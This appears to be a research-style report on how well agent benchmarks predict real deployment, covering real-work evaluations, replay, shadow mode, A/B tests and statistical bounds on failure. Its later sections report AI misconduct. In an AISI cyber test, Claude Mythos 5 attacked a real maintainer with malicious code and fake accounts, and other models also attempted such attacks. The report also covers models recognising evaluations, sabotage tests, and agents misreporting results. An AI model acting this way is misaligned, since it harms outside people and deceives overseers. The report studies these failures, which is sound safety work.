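METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is twice as fast as before and the causes add up, it would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR calls this judgment substantially uncertain but is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration.

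Outsiders can't check much of the case because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other AI developers move faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR to be implying that the hidden case is stronger than the published one. That may be right, but METR also notes that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz adds that public models alone would support a weaker conclusion, because the acceleration is clear only when the data include Anthropic's unreleased models.

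METR had good access and some independence. According to the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), donations fund METR and it takes no payment for its assessments, although AI companies let it use their models for free. It also doesn't accept every argument from Anthropic. In May 2026, METR judged that a survey of Anthropic's staff about their use of AI provided little evidence about risk, partly because of the small sample and how the questions were framed.

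The assessment measures the results of real work with another set of benchmarks, so it doesn't show that benchmark scores carry over to deployment. Better tuning of Anthropic's models for those benchmarks would also have made the index rise faster. METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks and offers two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4: the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

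Even so, a large contribution from AI would mean that agents can be very useful in the field while failing often. Anthropic's researchers can choose which jobs to give an agent, run several attempts and throw away the bad ones. An agent can be useful this way without matching an employee. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees. Yet in the study described earlier, scientists who used an agent to reproduce published results finished in about half the time.

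### Task choice, supervision and workflow

Most field studies measure only the total in the earlier formula for field success, not the results under each set of conditions. People may give a better agent harder work, which can hide the improvement, as in this invented example.

| | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Easy requests accepted | 90% | 95% |
| Hard requests accepted | 40% | 60% |
| Share of requests that are hard | 20% | 50% |
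| All requests accepted | 80% | 77.5% |

The new agent is better at both kinds of work, but its overall acceptance rate is lower. A company that looked only at the last row might go back to the old agent. The overall rate can also rise without any change in the agent, if a team learns to avoid giving it tasks it tends to fail.

Supervision also affects the results. When developers correct an agent's patches before submitting them, the acceptance rate reflects the developers' work as well as the agent's. The teams Pan and colleagues studied build expert checks into their systems, so their agents' results are partly due to the experts.

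The rest of the workflow can also limit gains. Suppose writing a change takes four hours and waiting for review takes two days. An agent that cuts the writing to one hour shortens the whole process by about 6%. Customers would hardly notice, even if the agent's benchmark score had doubled. Chan and colleagues cite such frictions as a reason benchmark results may not translate directly into productivity.

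### What a valid comparison would need

To measure the difference between a benchmark and deployment, a study would have to change the setting and keep everything else the same.

| Keep the same | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|
| Model version | A newer model's gains can hide a loss caused by the move to deployment |
| Harness | Extra tools or time can change the score by tens of points |
| Task type | Harder requests look like a weakness of the agent |
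| Standard of judgment | The result mixes the agent's failures with the reviewers' stricter taste |

A company could measure the difference on its own work. It would pick incoming requests at random, before anyone decided whether they suited the agent, and save a copy of the systems as each one arrived. The agent would do each job in the live systems. The same model in the same harness would also do it in the copy, after someone had clarified the request and tidied the environment as a benchmark builder would. Reviewers who didn't know which setting each result came from would then decide whether to accept it.

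The reviewers should judge the agent's live work before anyone corrects it, and the company should record separately how much help people gave the agent. Abandoned jobs have to count as failures, or the study will have the same problem METR had when developers dropped tasks. A second check some months later would find changes the team had since reverted or repaired.

A study comparing an agent's performance on a benchmark and in deployment would need about 350 tasks in each setting to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in acceptance from 70% to 60%, if the two settings used different tasks. Using the same tasks in both would usually reduce that number, because differences in task difficulty would cancel out. The study would still provide little evidence about severe failures that happen once in a thousand jobs.

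Some of the experiments described earlier come close to isolating single causes. METR's maintainer study changed how agents' work was judged, and the comparison of live websites with their copies changed the environment. Adding up the gaps measured in these experiments wouldn't give the total difference, because the experiments used different agents and tasks, and the causes can overlap. For example, an agent that misreads an unclear request fails whether or not the website also blocks it.

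## Evaluations built from real work and live use

A comparison like that would be expensive, so evaluators usually reproduce only part of deployment. Some collect jobs that freelancers have finished, and some apply an employer's standards. A company with a product in use can also record its users' requests or send some of them to a new agent.

| Design | What it takes from deployment | Cause of the difference it removes | What it leaves out | Main cost |
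|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks from paid work | Briefs, files and finished products | Tasks chosen because a program can check them | Live systems, and clients who answer questions or ask for revisions | Collecting projects and judging the results |
| An employer's standards | The judgment of people who do the job | The gap between a checker and a reviewer | Help from colleagues, and other employers' work | Skilled staff's time |
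| Replay | Recorded requests and their context | Tidied requests and invented data | Whatever would have followed a different action | Storing private data |
| Parallel running | Live requests and live data | Outdated data and hand-picked tasks | The effects of the agent's actions | Doing the work twice |
| Limited release | Real users and real consequences | Most of the remaining causes | Rare failures and late ones | Harm to some users |

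### Tasks from paid work

Scale Labs and the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, built the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 freelance projects in 23 fields. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, professionals spent more than 6,000 hours on them, or about 25 hours per project. The agent gets the client's brief and files and works alone. Human evaluators then compare its product with the one the professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's product to be at least as good.

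When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent had a rate of 2.5%, or six projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8%, or 38 projects, for Claude Fable 5, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* and Import AI (2026) both give Fable 5's rate as 16.1%. These results seem to be the latest, but they are from July 2026 and don't cover this autumn's models.

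Better models explain only part of the rise, because the evaluators also improved the setup. They ran the three newer models in Claude Code or Codex CLI, with over 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. A second agent criticized each product, and the first revised it until the critic accepted it or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. If every Fable 5 attempt had used its whole budget, each acceptable product would have cost about $950 ($150 ÷ 0.158). The professionals' projects were worth $600 on average. Most attempts cost less than the limit, but a client would also have to pay somebody to check the products, since only about one in six was acceptable.

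One client wanted an engagement ring redrawn with a differently shaped stone. Fable 5's design was much better than earlier models', but its rounded prongs still looked unprofessional. For a bathroom renovation, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture that anyone would have accepted on its own. The 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was misshapen and had no surface textures.

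In GDPval, which OpenAI published in 2025, experts also compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. gu-log's *An Epoch AI Researcher Tested It* (2026) mentions headlines saying that GPT-5.2 had reached expert level on it. The newer GPT-5.5 did much worse on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark from UC Berkeley. Its 1,490 assignments, such as preparing a legal filing or building a financial model, come from more than 250 professionals in 55 industries. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026), GPT-5.5 in Codex had the best pass rate, 26.2%. On the hardest assignments, the average pass rate was 2.6%, and Claude Code with Opus 4.7 passed none.

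A newer model is unlikely to be that much worse at professional work, so most of the difference probably comes from the tests. Many of the Berkeley assignments would take a person days or weeks. The scoring is also stricter, because one serious mistake or missing file fails a whole assignment on Agents' Last Exam, whereas a flawed product can win on GDPval if the professional's is flawed too. GDPval's kind of comparison might be more useful to an advertising agency choosing between drafts, and a strict pass or fail to a law firm filing court documents.

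*What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviews GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and a similar test called APEX-Agents. Brand and Burnham expect progress on these benchmarks to correlate with real usefulness. But the tasks are well defined and come with most of what the agent needs, so even a very high score wouldn't show that an agent could do a whole job.

Evaluators also disagree about which jobs to include. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticize GDPval and Agents' Last Exam for choosing fields by their share of the economy or from a standard list of occupations. Their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in fields where they expect the strongest models to matter most, such as chip design, quantitative trading and biology. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra had the top score of 19.3%, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 16.4%.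 This disagreement is about the weights in the formula for field success. Neither set of weights will match a particular company's work, so a company would do better to look at the scores for its own field.

The scores also depend on how evaluators count tasks that a model's safety filters block. GDPx's main ranking counts blocked tasks as failures, and a second ranking leaves out the three fields where the filters sometimes block tasks.

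### Work graded by the people who do it

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, has tested whether agents could do its own staff's jobs. For *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026), Epoch researcher Anson Ho gave agents three tasks from an ordinary work week, and they failed all three. In October, Epoch published a larger test, the Epoch Automation Reports.

Mantell and Stewart, in *The Epoch Brief* (2026), describe a test of six models on 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. Each model got its own workspace, a Google account, and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. Epoch's staff graded the results by hand, using the standards they apply to each other's work.

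In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with work that met an average of 65% of rubric items for each model. They explain that only a score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely hand the task over. Epoch would have rejected any of these products or sent it back if an employee had submitted it.

A reviewer doesn't know in advance which third of the items is wrong and has to check everything, so meeting 65% of them doesn't mean the agents saved two-thirds of the labor. The items the agents met may also have been the easier ones. For example, the agents suggested promising research directions but struggled to turn them into runnable experiments.

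Astra's pilot experiment shows how one missed item can make a report misleading. Astra had to test several language models, but it set the limit on their output tokens too low, so in 22% of the runs the model reached the limit before giving an answer. Astra missed this fault in its setup and reported the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. Raising the limit and rerunning the tests would have been easy, but a manager who trusted the report might have planned a full study around a false finding. A checker that looked only for a completed experiment and a written conclusion would have passed the work.

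Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphic design style but still produced a chart so crowded that readers would have missed the point. Epoch's designer made a clean, simple one. In general, the agents did better on coding and data analysis than on tasks where they had to infer a standard from examples.

The test applies the same standards as the people who accept the work, at least at Epoch. It also requires agents to find context that most benchmarks supply. But the agents couldn't ask a colleague whether a limit looked right, as a new employee could. Eleven tasks from one research institute also provide little evidence of how agents would do at an insurance company.

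The test's strongest link to deployment is a chart task it no longer includes. Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart on its first try, so Epoch removed the task and now partly automates that step in its daily work. Hong and colleagues expect the same to happen with other tasks. But if Epoch keeps removing tasks once agents can do them, its average score will understate progress, because only the harder tasks will remain.

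Epoch repeated the test in November. According to Hong, the six models that fell short included GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, the two highest scorers on Epoch's general index of AI capabilities.

### Replaying recorded requests

A company can save the requests its product receives, along with the files and history available at the time, and run a new version on the recordings. The developers of GitHub Copilot do this for the model that suggests edits while a programmer types. That model isn't an agent, but the procedure would be similar for one. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a simulator that rebuilds the programmer's workspace from a recording and runs the new model to get its suggestion. People have already labeled some possible suggestions as good, acceptable or bad, and a language model judges any new suggestion that doesn't match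 one of these.

One group of recordings captures situations where the developers had noticed unwanted suggestions, and a model scores well by not making those suggestions. These recordings can measure unrequested help, which a test of finished tasks usually leaves out.

Replay works best for a single response. Suppose a recorded agent asked a user which of two files to edit, and the user answered. If the new agent edits a file without asking, the recording doesn't contain the user's reaction to that edit, and the rest of the recording no longer applies. The evaluator can stop there or have a simulated user continue, but the second option brings back the problems of simulated users.

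In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) tested a tool-using assistant at Meta mostly by cutting recorded conversations just after a user message, discarding the original reply, and having the new version write its own. A language model chose where to cut, looking for messages that a strong assistant would probably handle differently from a weak one, so greetings and trivial requests rarely appear. This makes the test better at distinguishing two versions, but the average score no longer describes how the assistant performs on everyday traffic.

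Recordings can also contain private messages, passwords and company code. ShellBench's model-written scenarios reduce that problem, but no user actually sent them.

### Running an agent silently beside people

In parallel running, often called shadow mode, the agent receives live requests while the existing staff or software keep handling them. The agent records what it would have done, and nobody acts on that record. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) specifies that the agent may read real inputs but may not change outside systems or do anything irreversible.

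Suppose an airline has a refund agent and its staff handle the same requests. The agent and the employee agree on most of them, but when they disagree, someone has to decide which was right, since the employee may have misread the policy. Reviewing only the disagreements saves time but misses every case in which both made the same mistake, so the airline should also review a random sample of the agreements.

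*The Integrator Advantage*, a 2026 plan for smaller companies adopting agents, calls parallel running "the most important discipline" and predicts that it will expose missing data, fragile connections between systems, and corrections that employees make without recording them. For example, an accounts clerk may know that one supplier always enters the wrong tax code, and fix it out of habit. If the written procedure omits this correction, a benchmark built from that procedure will omit it too. When the agent and the clerk process the same invoices in parallel, their results will differ on every invoice from that supplier.

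Parallel running also suits work where mistakes are dangerous. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends it for high-risk clinical uses, where a full randomized trial may not be feasible. Staff can measure accuracy on current cases without exposing patients to the output.

Blocking the agent's actions hides some of the failures that matter most. The agent described earlier, which charged a customer twice after a timeout, could not make that mistake in shadow mode because shadow mode would block its first charge. If later steps depend on the result of a blocked action, the evaluator has to invent that result. Users also don't see the agent's answers, so they can't correct them or be misled by them.

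Researchers have applied a version of this method to AI research by giving an agent ample resources and the central question of a high-quality paper that wasn't yet public, then asking the paper's authors to grade the answer as they would a conference submission. The agent couldn't have seen the paper in training, and the graders had worked on the question themselves. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* concludes that such research remains hard for leading agents, but it describes the findings as tentative and says a larger sample is planned. The method requires authors who are willing to grade, and each question can be used only until its paper becomes public.

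### Limited release

In a limited release, the new agent handles a small share of real requests, and the company can switch back to the old system if something goes wrong. If the company assigns users to the two versions at random (an A/B test), it can attribute a difference in results to the new version.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out a typical order for testing and deploying systems that learn to control equipment: tests on held-out cases, simulated stress, replay, parallel running, a limited release and finally full deployment. Each step requires more resources or carries more risk than the one before, so the early steps should remove the worst candidates.

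Copilot's A/B tests measured effects that a replay of the model alone would miss. When the developers stopped the editor from repeating suggestions that users had ignored, without changing the model, users dismissed 22.4% fewer suggestions. In a separate test, a new model together with changes to the editor reduced dismissals by only 10.1%.

That test also shows that live results can be ambiguous. On its own, the 10.1% reduction in dismissals would suggest that the new version was an improvement, but it was not statistically significant once the developers corrected for having measured many outcomes. The estimates of how much suggested code programmers accepted and kept showed no gain; they were slightly negative, though also not significant.

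Live tests are slow as well. At Meta, each result took seven days, and an experiment could compare only a handful of the versions that teams wanted to try. A small release can also miss rare failures, and each one it does reveal harms real users.

### What realism costs

A frozen benchmark lets later researchers test agents on the same tasks, but a limited release can't be repeated under the same conditions because the users, data and traffic will have changed. Splitting live requests at random between two agents allows a fair comparison of those two, but a third agent tested a month later can't be fairly compared with them. Replaying recorded requests allows later comparisons for as long as the recordings still resemble what users ask for.

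Human grading is hard to scale. The Center for AI Safety tried to replace the Remote Labor Index's human evaluators with an agent that opened the AI's work and the human reference in the proper software, then decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. The researchers set the agent's passing threshold so that its overall pass rate on four earlier models matched the human evaluators' rate, then used it to grade two newer models.

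| Models | Accepted by people | Accepted by the automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models, used to set the threshold | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The automated judge still ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, so it could help a developer choose between versions. But its estimates of how much work agents can do were wrong by a factor of two or three, and only for the models whose results people most wanted to know. An agent that is poor at operating 3D software is also poor at judging 3D work, so it can easily miss a fault like the one behind GPT-5.5's bathroom picture. OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval came closer to human judgment. It agreed with human experts about 5 percentage points less often than the experts agreed with one another, and OpenAI doesn't consider it a full substitute for them.

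Keeping tasks private limits contamination, and companies can't publish their customers' messages anyway. But outside auditors found the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro because they could read the tasks. Li and colleagues withhold the internal identifiers of their test set, and outsiders have no way to check Meta's recorded conversations for faults. Publishing a small part of a private set, as ExpertCrowd-SWE did, lets others see what the tasks are like, but not check each one.

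### Whether these tests predict results in the field

Nobody seems to have tested whether GDPval, the Remote Labor Index, Agents' Last Exam or the Epoch Automation Reports predict an agent's results in deployment better than ordinary benchmarks do. There is good reason to expect that they do, because their tasks look more like real work.

The gap extends beyond agents. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) observes that researchers rarely compare benchmarks with the deployment outcomes they are supposed to represent. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examines 56 benchmarks and reports that few if any have been formally studied to check whether they measure the ability they are named for.

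*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), a study of commonsense tests, separates two questions that a proper trial would have to answer. Criterion validity is whether a benchmark's scores correlate with an external outcome that people care about. Incremental validity is whether the scores add anything to what a measure of general ability already predicts. A buyer needs incremental validity, because if the Remote Labor Index ranked agents in the same order as a cheap coding benchmark, paying people to judge 240 projects would not help the buyer choose.

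Incremental validity is hard to show because newer models tend to be better at almost everything. Over two years, scores on nearly any benchmark will rise with nearly any measure of success in the field. A fair test would therefore compare agents released at about the same time, but there are few of those. With ten agents, an observed correlation of 0.6 between benchmark scores and field results could reflect a true correlation anywhere from about zero to 0.9.

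The Remote Labor Index hints that coding results can be a poor guide to other work. METR's time horizon is based on the assumption that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI, but agents were no less successful on freelance projects that took professionals longer. Agents could make some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. A client therefore can't use a time horizon measured on software tasks to decide which freelance projects to give to agents.

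The best direct evidence about prediction comes from Meta, where Li and colleagues had each new version of the assistant answer 4,832 recorded conversations. A classifier trained on past users' behavior estimated how likely the user was to return within six hours. A formula then converted the difference between two versions' estimates into a forecast of the change in engagement over a seven-day A/B test. The researchers fixed the formula and applied it to eight later experiments containing 113 comparisons.

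They scored the forecasts with F1, which combines the share of predicted changes that were right with the share of real changes that were predicted. The forecasts reached 81.1% and never predicted a significant change in the wrong direction. Forecasts based on the classifier's raw score, without the formula, reached 34.3% and got the direction wrong 31 times, so testing on real conversations was not enough for good predictions. On comparisons shared by all the methods, the full method scored 25.7 points higher than the best of five other offline tests the company used.

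But those five weren't ordinary agent benchmarks, and engagement isn't the same as useful work. For example, users had seemed to like the flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI later withdrew. The forecasts were also less accurate when the two versions were similar in general ability, which is when a developer most needs help choosing. Li and colleagues made every forecast before its experiment began, but they decided how to analyze the forecasts afterwards.

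*A/B Agent* (2026) describes a smaller success with an agent that proposes changes for companies to A/B test. A separate language model scored the proposals, and its correctness scores correlated at 0.74 with the live results. These scores could help a company decide which proposals to try first, but the result concerns the quality of individual proposals and doesn't compare the scores with a standard benchmark.

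Copilot's developers found that their offline tests predicted live results imperfectly, so they kept several kinds of test and also ran A/B experiments. Li and colleagues likewise use their forecasts only to decide which versions to try first, and use the randomized experiment to decide whether to launch.

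## What test results can support in a risk assessment before release

Before release, a developer has to infer from tests what an agent is able to do and what it will tend to do in use. A company can run a live experiment to choose between two versions of an assistant, but not to find out whether a new model will delete customers' data or attack somebody's servers, because the experiment itself would do the harm.

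### Ability and tendency

Evidence that an agent can't break into a server would support a decision to release it, as would evidence that it won't try, but the two need different tests. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, considers tendency much harder to test than ability, because testers have to establish whether a model will actually misbehave when it has the opportunity.

| | Ability | Tendency |
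|---|---|---|
| Question | Can the agent do this when it tries? | Will the agent do this when nobody has asked for it? |
| Good test conditions | The best tools and prompts, many attempts, safeguards off | Ordinary requests in realistic surroundings, with a chance to misbehave |
| What a positive result shows | The agent can do it | The agent sometimes does it under such conditions |
| What a clean result leaves open | Better tools or prompts might have succeeded | The trigger may be rare, or the agent may have recognized the test |

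Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) combines the two kinds of evidence. Its argument about misalignment, meaning a model acting on aims its developer didn't intend, has eight claims. The first, about ability, is that the models are unlikely to be concealing strong skills. The third, about tendency, is that severe, undetected misalignment throughout a model's behavior is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this with its experience of earlier models, experiments with adversarial training, a review of how the current models were trained, and its alignment tests. It judges that each of the four alone makes hidden misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger conclusion depends on combining them, which works only if they don't all miss the same problems.

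Other claims apply if the first few are wrong. Anthropic considers its safeguards likely to prevent a catastrophe if the misalignment is known to it or appears only in some contexts, but only "somewhat likely" to prevent one if the misalignment is both hidden and pervasive.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Outsiders with this kind of access can find gaps in the reasoning but can't rerun the tests. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions.

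### Errors in both directions

A tidy sandbox, a leaked solution or a lax checker can make an agent look more useful than it is, but with dangerous abilities, a score that is too low is the more serious mistake. Scores can be too low when elicitation is weak, meaning that testers put too little effort into the prompts, tools and settings that bring out a model's best performance. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, scored about twice as high on browser vulnerabilities with fewer limits on its runs. Someone who wants to misuse a model has no reason to keep to the tester's limits, and can spend months after release building a better harness. Broken tasks like those in SWE-Bench Pro can also hide an ability that a safety decision depends on.

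How to interpret a score therefore depends on whether the concern is reliability or misuse. If an agent solves 30% of a set of hacking tasks, a company that wants it for security work should allow for a lower rate on its own systems, while a developer worried about misuse should treat 30% as a minimum.

Tests of whether an agent tends to act harmfully can also give reassuring results because the agent lacks ability. It may have tried to do something harmful and failed, or given up because the task was too difficult. A more capable successor with the same tendency would succeed.

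### What a clean test rules out

Suppose an agent fails severely on a share q of its tasks. The chance that n independent runs all come out clean is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of q at which that chance drops to 5%:

**(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so q ≈ 3/n**

If an agent has no severe failures in n independent runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean runs the bound is 1%, so an agent that handles 100,000 tasks a day could still fail severely 1,000 times a day. The true rate may be far lower, but 300 runs are too few to show that. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take 300,000 clean runs.

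Other industries set much stricter targets. As Rabanser and colleagues note, US aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Proving that by testing alone would take 3 billion flight hours without such a failure, or more than 340,000 years for a single aircraft. Aircraft makers therefore also analyze how each part can fail and add backups, but nobody can yet analyze a language model this way.

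The formula also assumes that the runs are independent, that the tasks come from real use, and that the checker detects every failure. Each assumption can easily be wrong.

Repeating a task doesn't always add information. The airline test described earlier had 26 tasks, so running each one five times would give 130 results. If none failed, the upper bound on the failure rate would seem to be 2.3%. But if the agent always behaves the same way on a given task, the test contains only 26 independent results, and the bound is about 11%.

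Conditions missing from a test are a bigger problem than too few runs, because extra runs don't reveal how the agent handles those conditions. Suppose 5% of real tasks involve expired logins, the agent fails half of those tasks, and the test includes none. Even if the agent passes a million test runs, it will fail 2.5% of its real tasks, or 2,500 a day if it handles 100,000.

If the checker catches only a share s of the failures, the bound becomes 3/(s × n). For example, the bound doubles if the checker misses half of the failures.

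Testers can learn more about rare misbehavior by testing each step separately. AISI has two tests of whether models sabotage safety research. In the first, testers give the model ordinary research tasks and check whether it starts sabotage unprompted. In the second, they give it a record of sabotage already under way and check whether it continues. In a hypothetical example, a model starts sabotage in at most 1% of runs in the first test and continues it in 4% of runs in the second. It would then carry out sabotage in at most about 0.04% of runs, but this calculation works only if the scripted beginnings resemble those the model would produce itself.

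### Models that recognize tests

Test awareness is a model's recognition that it is being evaluated, which may change how it behaves. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., AISI, 2026) distinguishes two beliefs that can bias results in opposite directions. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may do things it would avoid in reality, so the test overstates the danger. If the model instead thinks someone is testing its conduct, it may behave unusually well, and the test then understates the danger.

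Anthropic has examined its models' internal workings for signs that they believe they are being tested. It judged that this belief had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The forum writer cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this belief changes the model's behavior. Readers therefore don't know how much to adjust the results, or in which direction.

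As a rough correction, suppose a model recognizes 43% of 300 clean runs as tests and behaves well in those regardless of how it would act in deployment. That leaves 171 informative runs, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1% to about 1.8%. The real problem may be worse, because a model is probably most likely to recognize dramatic scenarios, which are the ones that test for severe failures.

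Building tests from real conversations can make them harder for models to recognize. In December 2025, OpenAI described replaying past ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, and using an automated grader to search a new model's replies for misbehavior. Models showed less awareness of being tested than they did with purpose-built prompts. The method also revealed an unfamiliar fault in GPT-5.1, which sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information.

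OpenAI has since applied the idea to agents by simulating its employees' Codex tasks, as it did when comparing Astra with Sol. The number of recorded tasks is an advantage. If a type of failure never appeared in 54,000 representative tasks, the upper bound on its frequency would be about six failures a day at 100,000 tasks a day. But the recorded tasks are ones people trusted an older model to do, and they may give a more capable model riskier work. As with any replay, the simulation also has to generate the results of any action that differs from the recording.

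Models can mistake real work for a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for simulation awareness in its internal deployment traffic. A model that makes this mistake may do real damage.

### A cyber test that reached real people

In July 2026, AISI gave several models a cybersecurity challenge in which they had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. It deliberately left internet access on and turned off the safeguards against misuse. In 10 of the 122 runs, AISI found that an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organizations. There were 19 such actions in total, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 went beyond the challenge in 9 of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

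In the most severe case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt failed, and AISI (2026) reports that it caused no real-world harm. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) quotes Anthropic calling the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". AISI acknowledged that its own choices in setting up the test partly enabled the behavior.

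Mythos 5 had written that the maintainer was simulated. To test whether this belief explained the attack, Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the run in a simulation with no internet access. They started the replay just before the model submitted the code, and they made up to 16 edits to the summary it used to keep track of its earlier work. The edits indicated that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise.

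With all 16 edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25. But when they stopped the task and asked about the situation, about four edits were enough for the model to say, more than half the time, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. An agent's answers to questions about what it should do are therefore weak evidence of how it will act during a long task. Several other models showed the same inconsistency, though for some it depended on the question's wording.

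Many of Mythos 5's reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated were poor. One was that the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human developers keep such a file. Every reason the researchers classed as clearly invalid supported the conclusion that the target wasn't real, which would have made the attack acceptable. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training favored finishing the task over weighing the evidence, but they had no access to the training details.

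They then built 100 simulated scenarios to find out how widespread the behavior was. In each one, the model had a cybersecurity challenge with a permitted target and a history of failed attempts. The table shows how often models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping short | Stated that tool results were fabricated |
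|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Outside the task or harmful | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Outside the task or harmful | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Outside the task or harmful | Under 10% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful | Under 10% |
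| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Outside the task or harmful | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 both made no attacks in testing, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because an attack looked impractical, so its attack rate of zero partly reflects limited ability. Its successors Sol and Astra attacked more often, and the researchers think greater ability might be part of the reason. Opus 4.8's attack rate of 8% may also be too low, because it ran out of room for its long reasoning in 153 of 200 runs.

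Opus 5.5 mostly declined because an attack would be harmful or outside its task, which is more reassuring. Its 300 runs without an attack put the upper bound on its attack rate at 1% for scenarios like these, or 3% if each of the 100 scenarios always ends the same way. But the newer Claude models considered that they might be in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better conduct and how much from recognizing the test.

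Astra's result is also hard to interpret. In OpenAI's tests on computer tasks, Sol caused misaligned outcomes about nine times as often as Astra, but in AISI's simulation, Astra attacked more than four times as often as Sol. A single figure for how well Astra behaves would hide this difference. Astra usually stated that its tool results in the simulation were fabricated, so it may have behaved differently than it would in a real system, but it was still exceeding its instructions.

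### Limiting what tests can miss

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, says that performance in tests before release doesn't reliably predict a system's usefulness or risk in practice. It calls this the "evaluation gap". It also warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from deployment, so tests could miss dangerous abilities.

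The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a 24-hour review that Anthropic held before wider internal use of Claude Mythos Preview as an agent. The most concerning behaviors appeared only after this review, during monitored internal use. The institute concludes that tests before release are still necessary, but control should depend mainly on staged deployment, live monitoring and repeated decisions about whether to continue.

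The 3/n bound shows how stages help, for example when the agent moves to the next stage only if it has had no severe failures so far.

| Stage | Tasks a day | Clean tasks beforehand | Upper bound on severe failures a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | 300 in tests | 10 |
| Second | 10,000 | 3,000 over three days | 10 |
| Third | 100,000 | 30,000 over three days | 10 |

A developer who went straight from 300 clean tests to 100,000 tasks a day could cause 1,000 severe failures a day. Two intermediate stages reduce that to 10 and add only six days. The calculation assumes that failures are discovered within three days, so it would not hold for a corrupted record that someone finds after a month. It also assumes that early users resemble later ones and that nobody changes the model or harness during the rollout.

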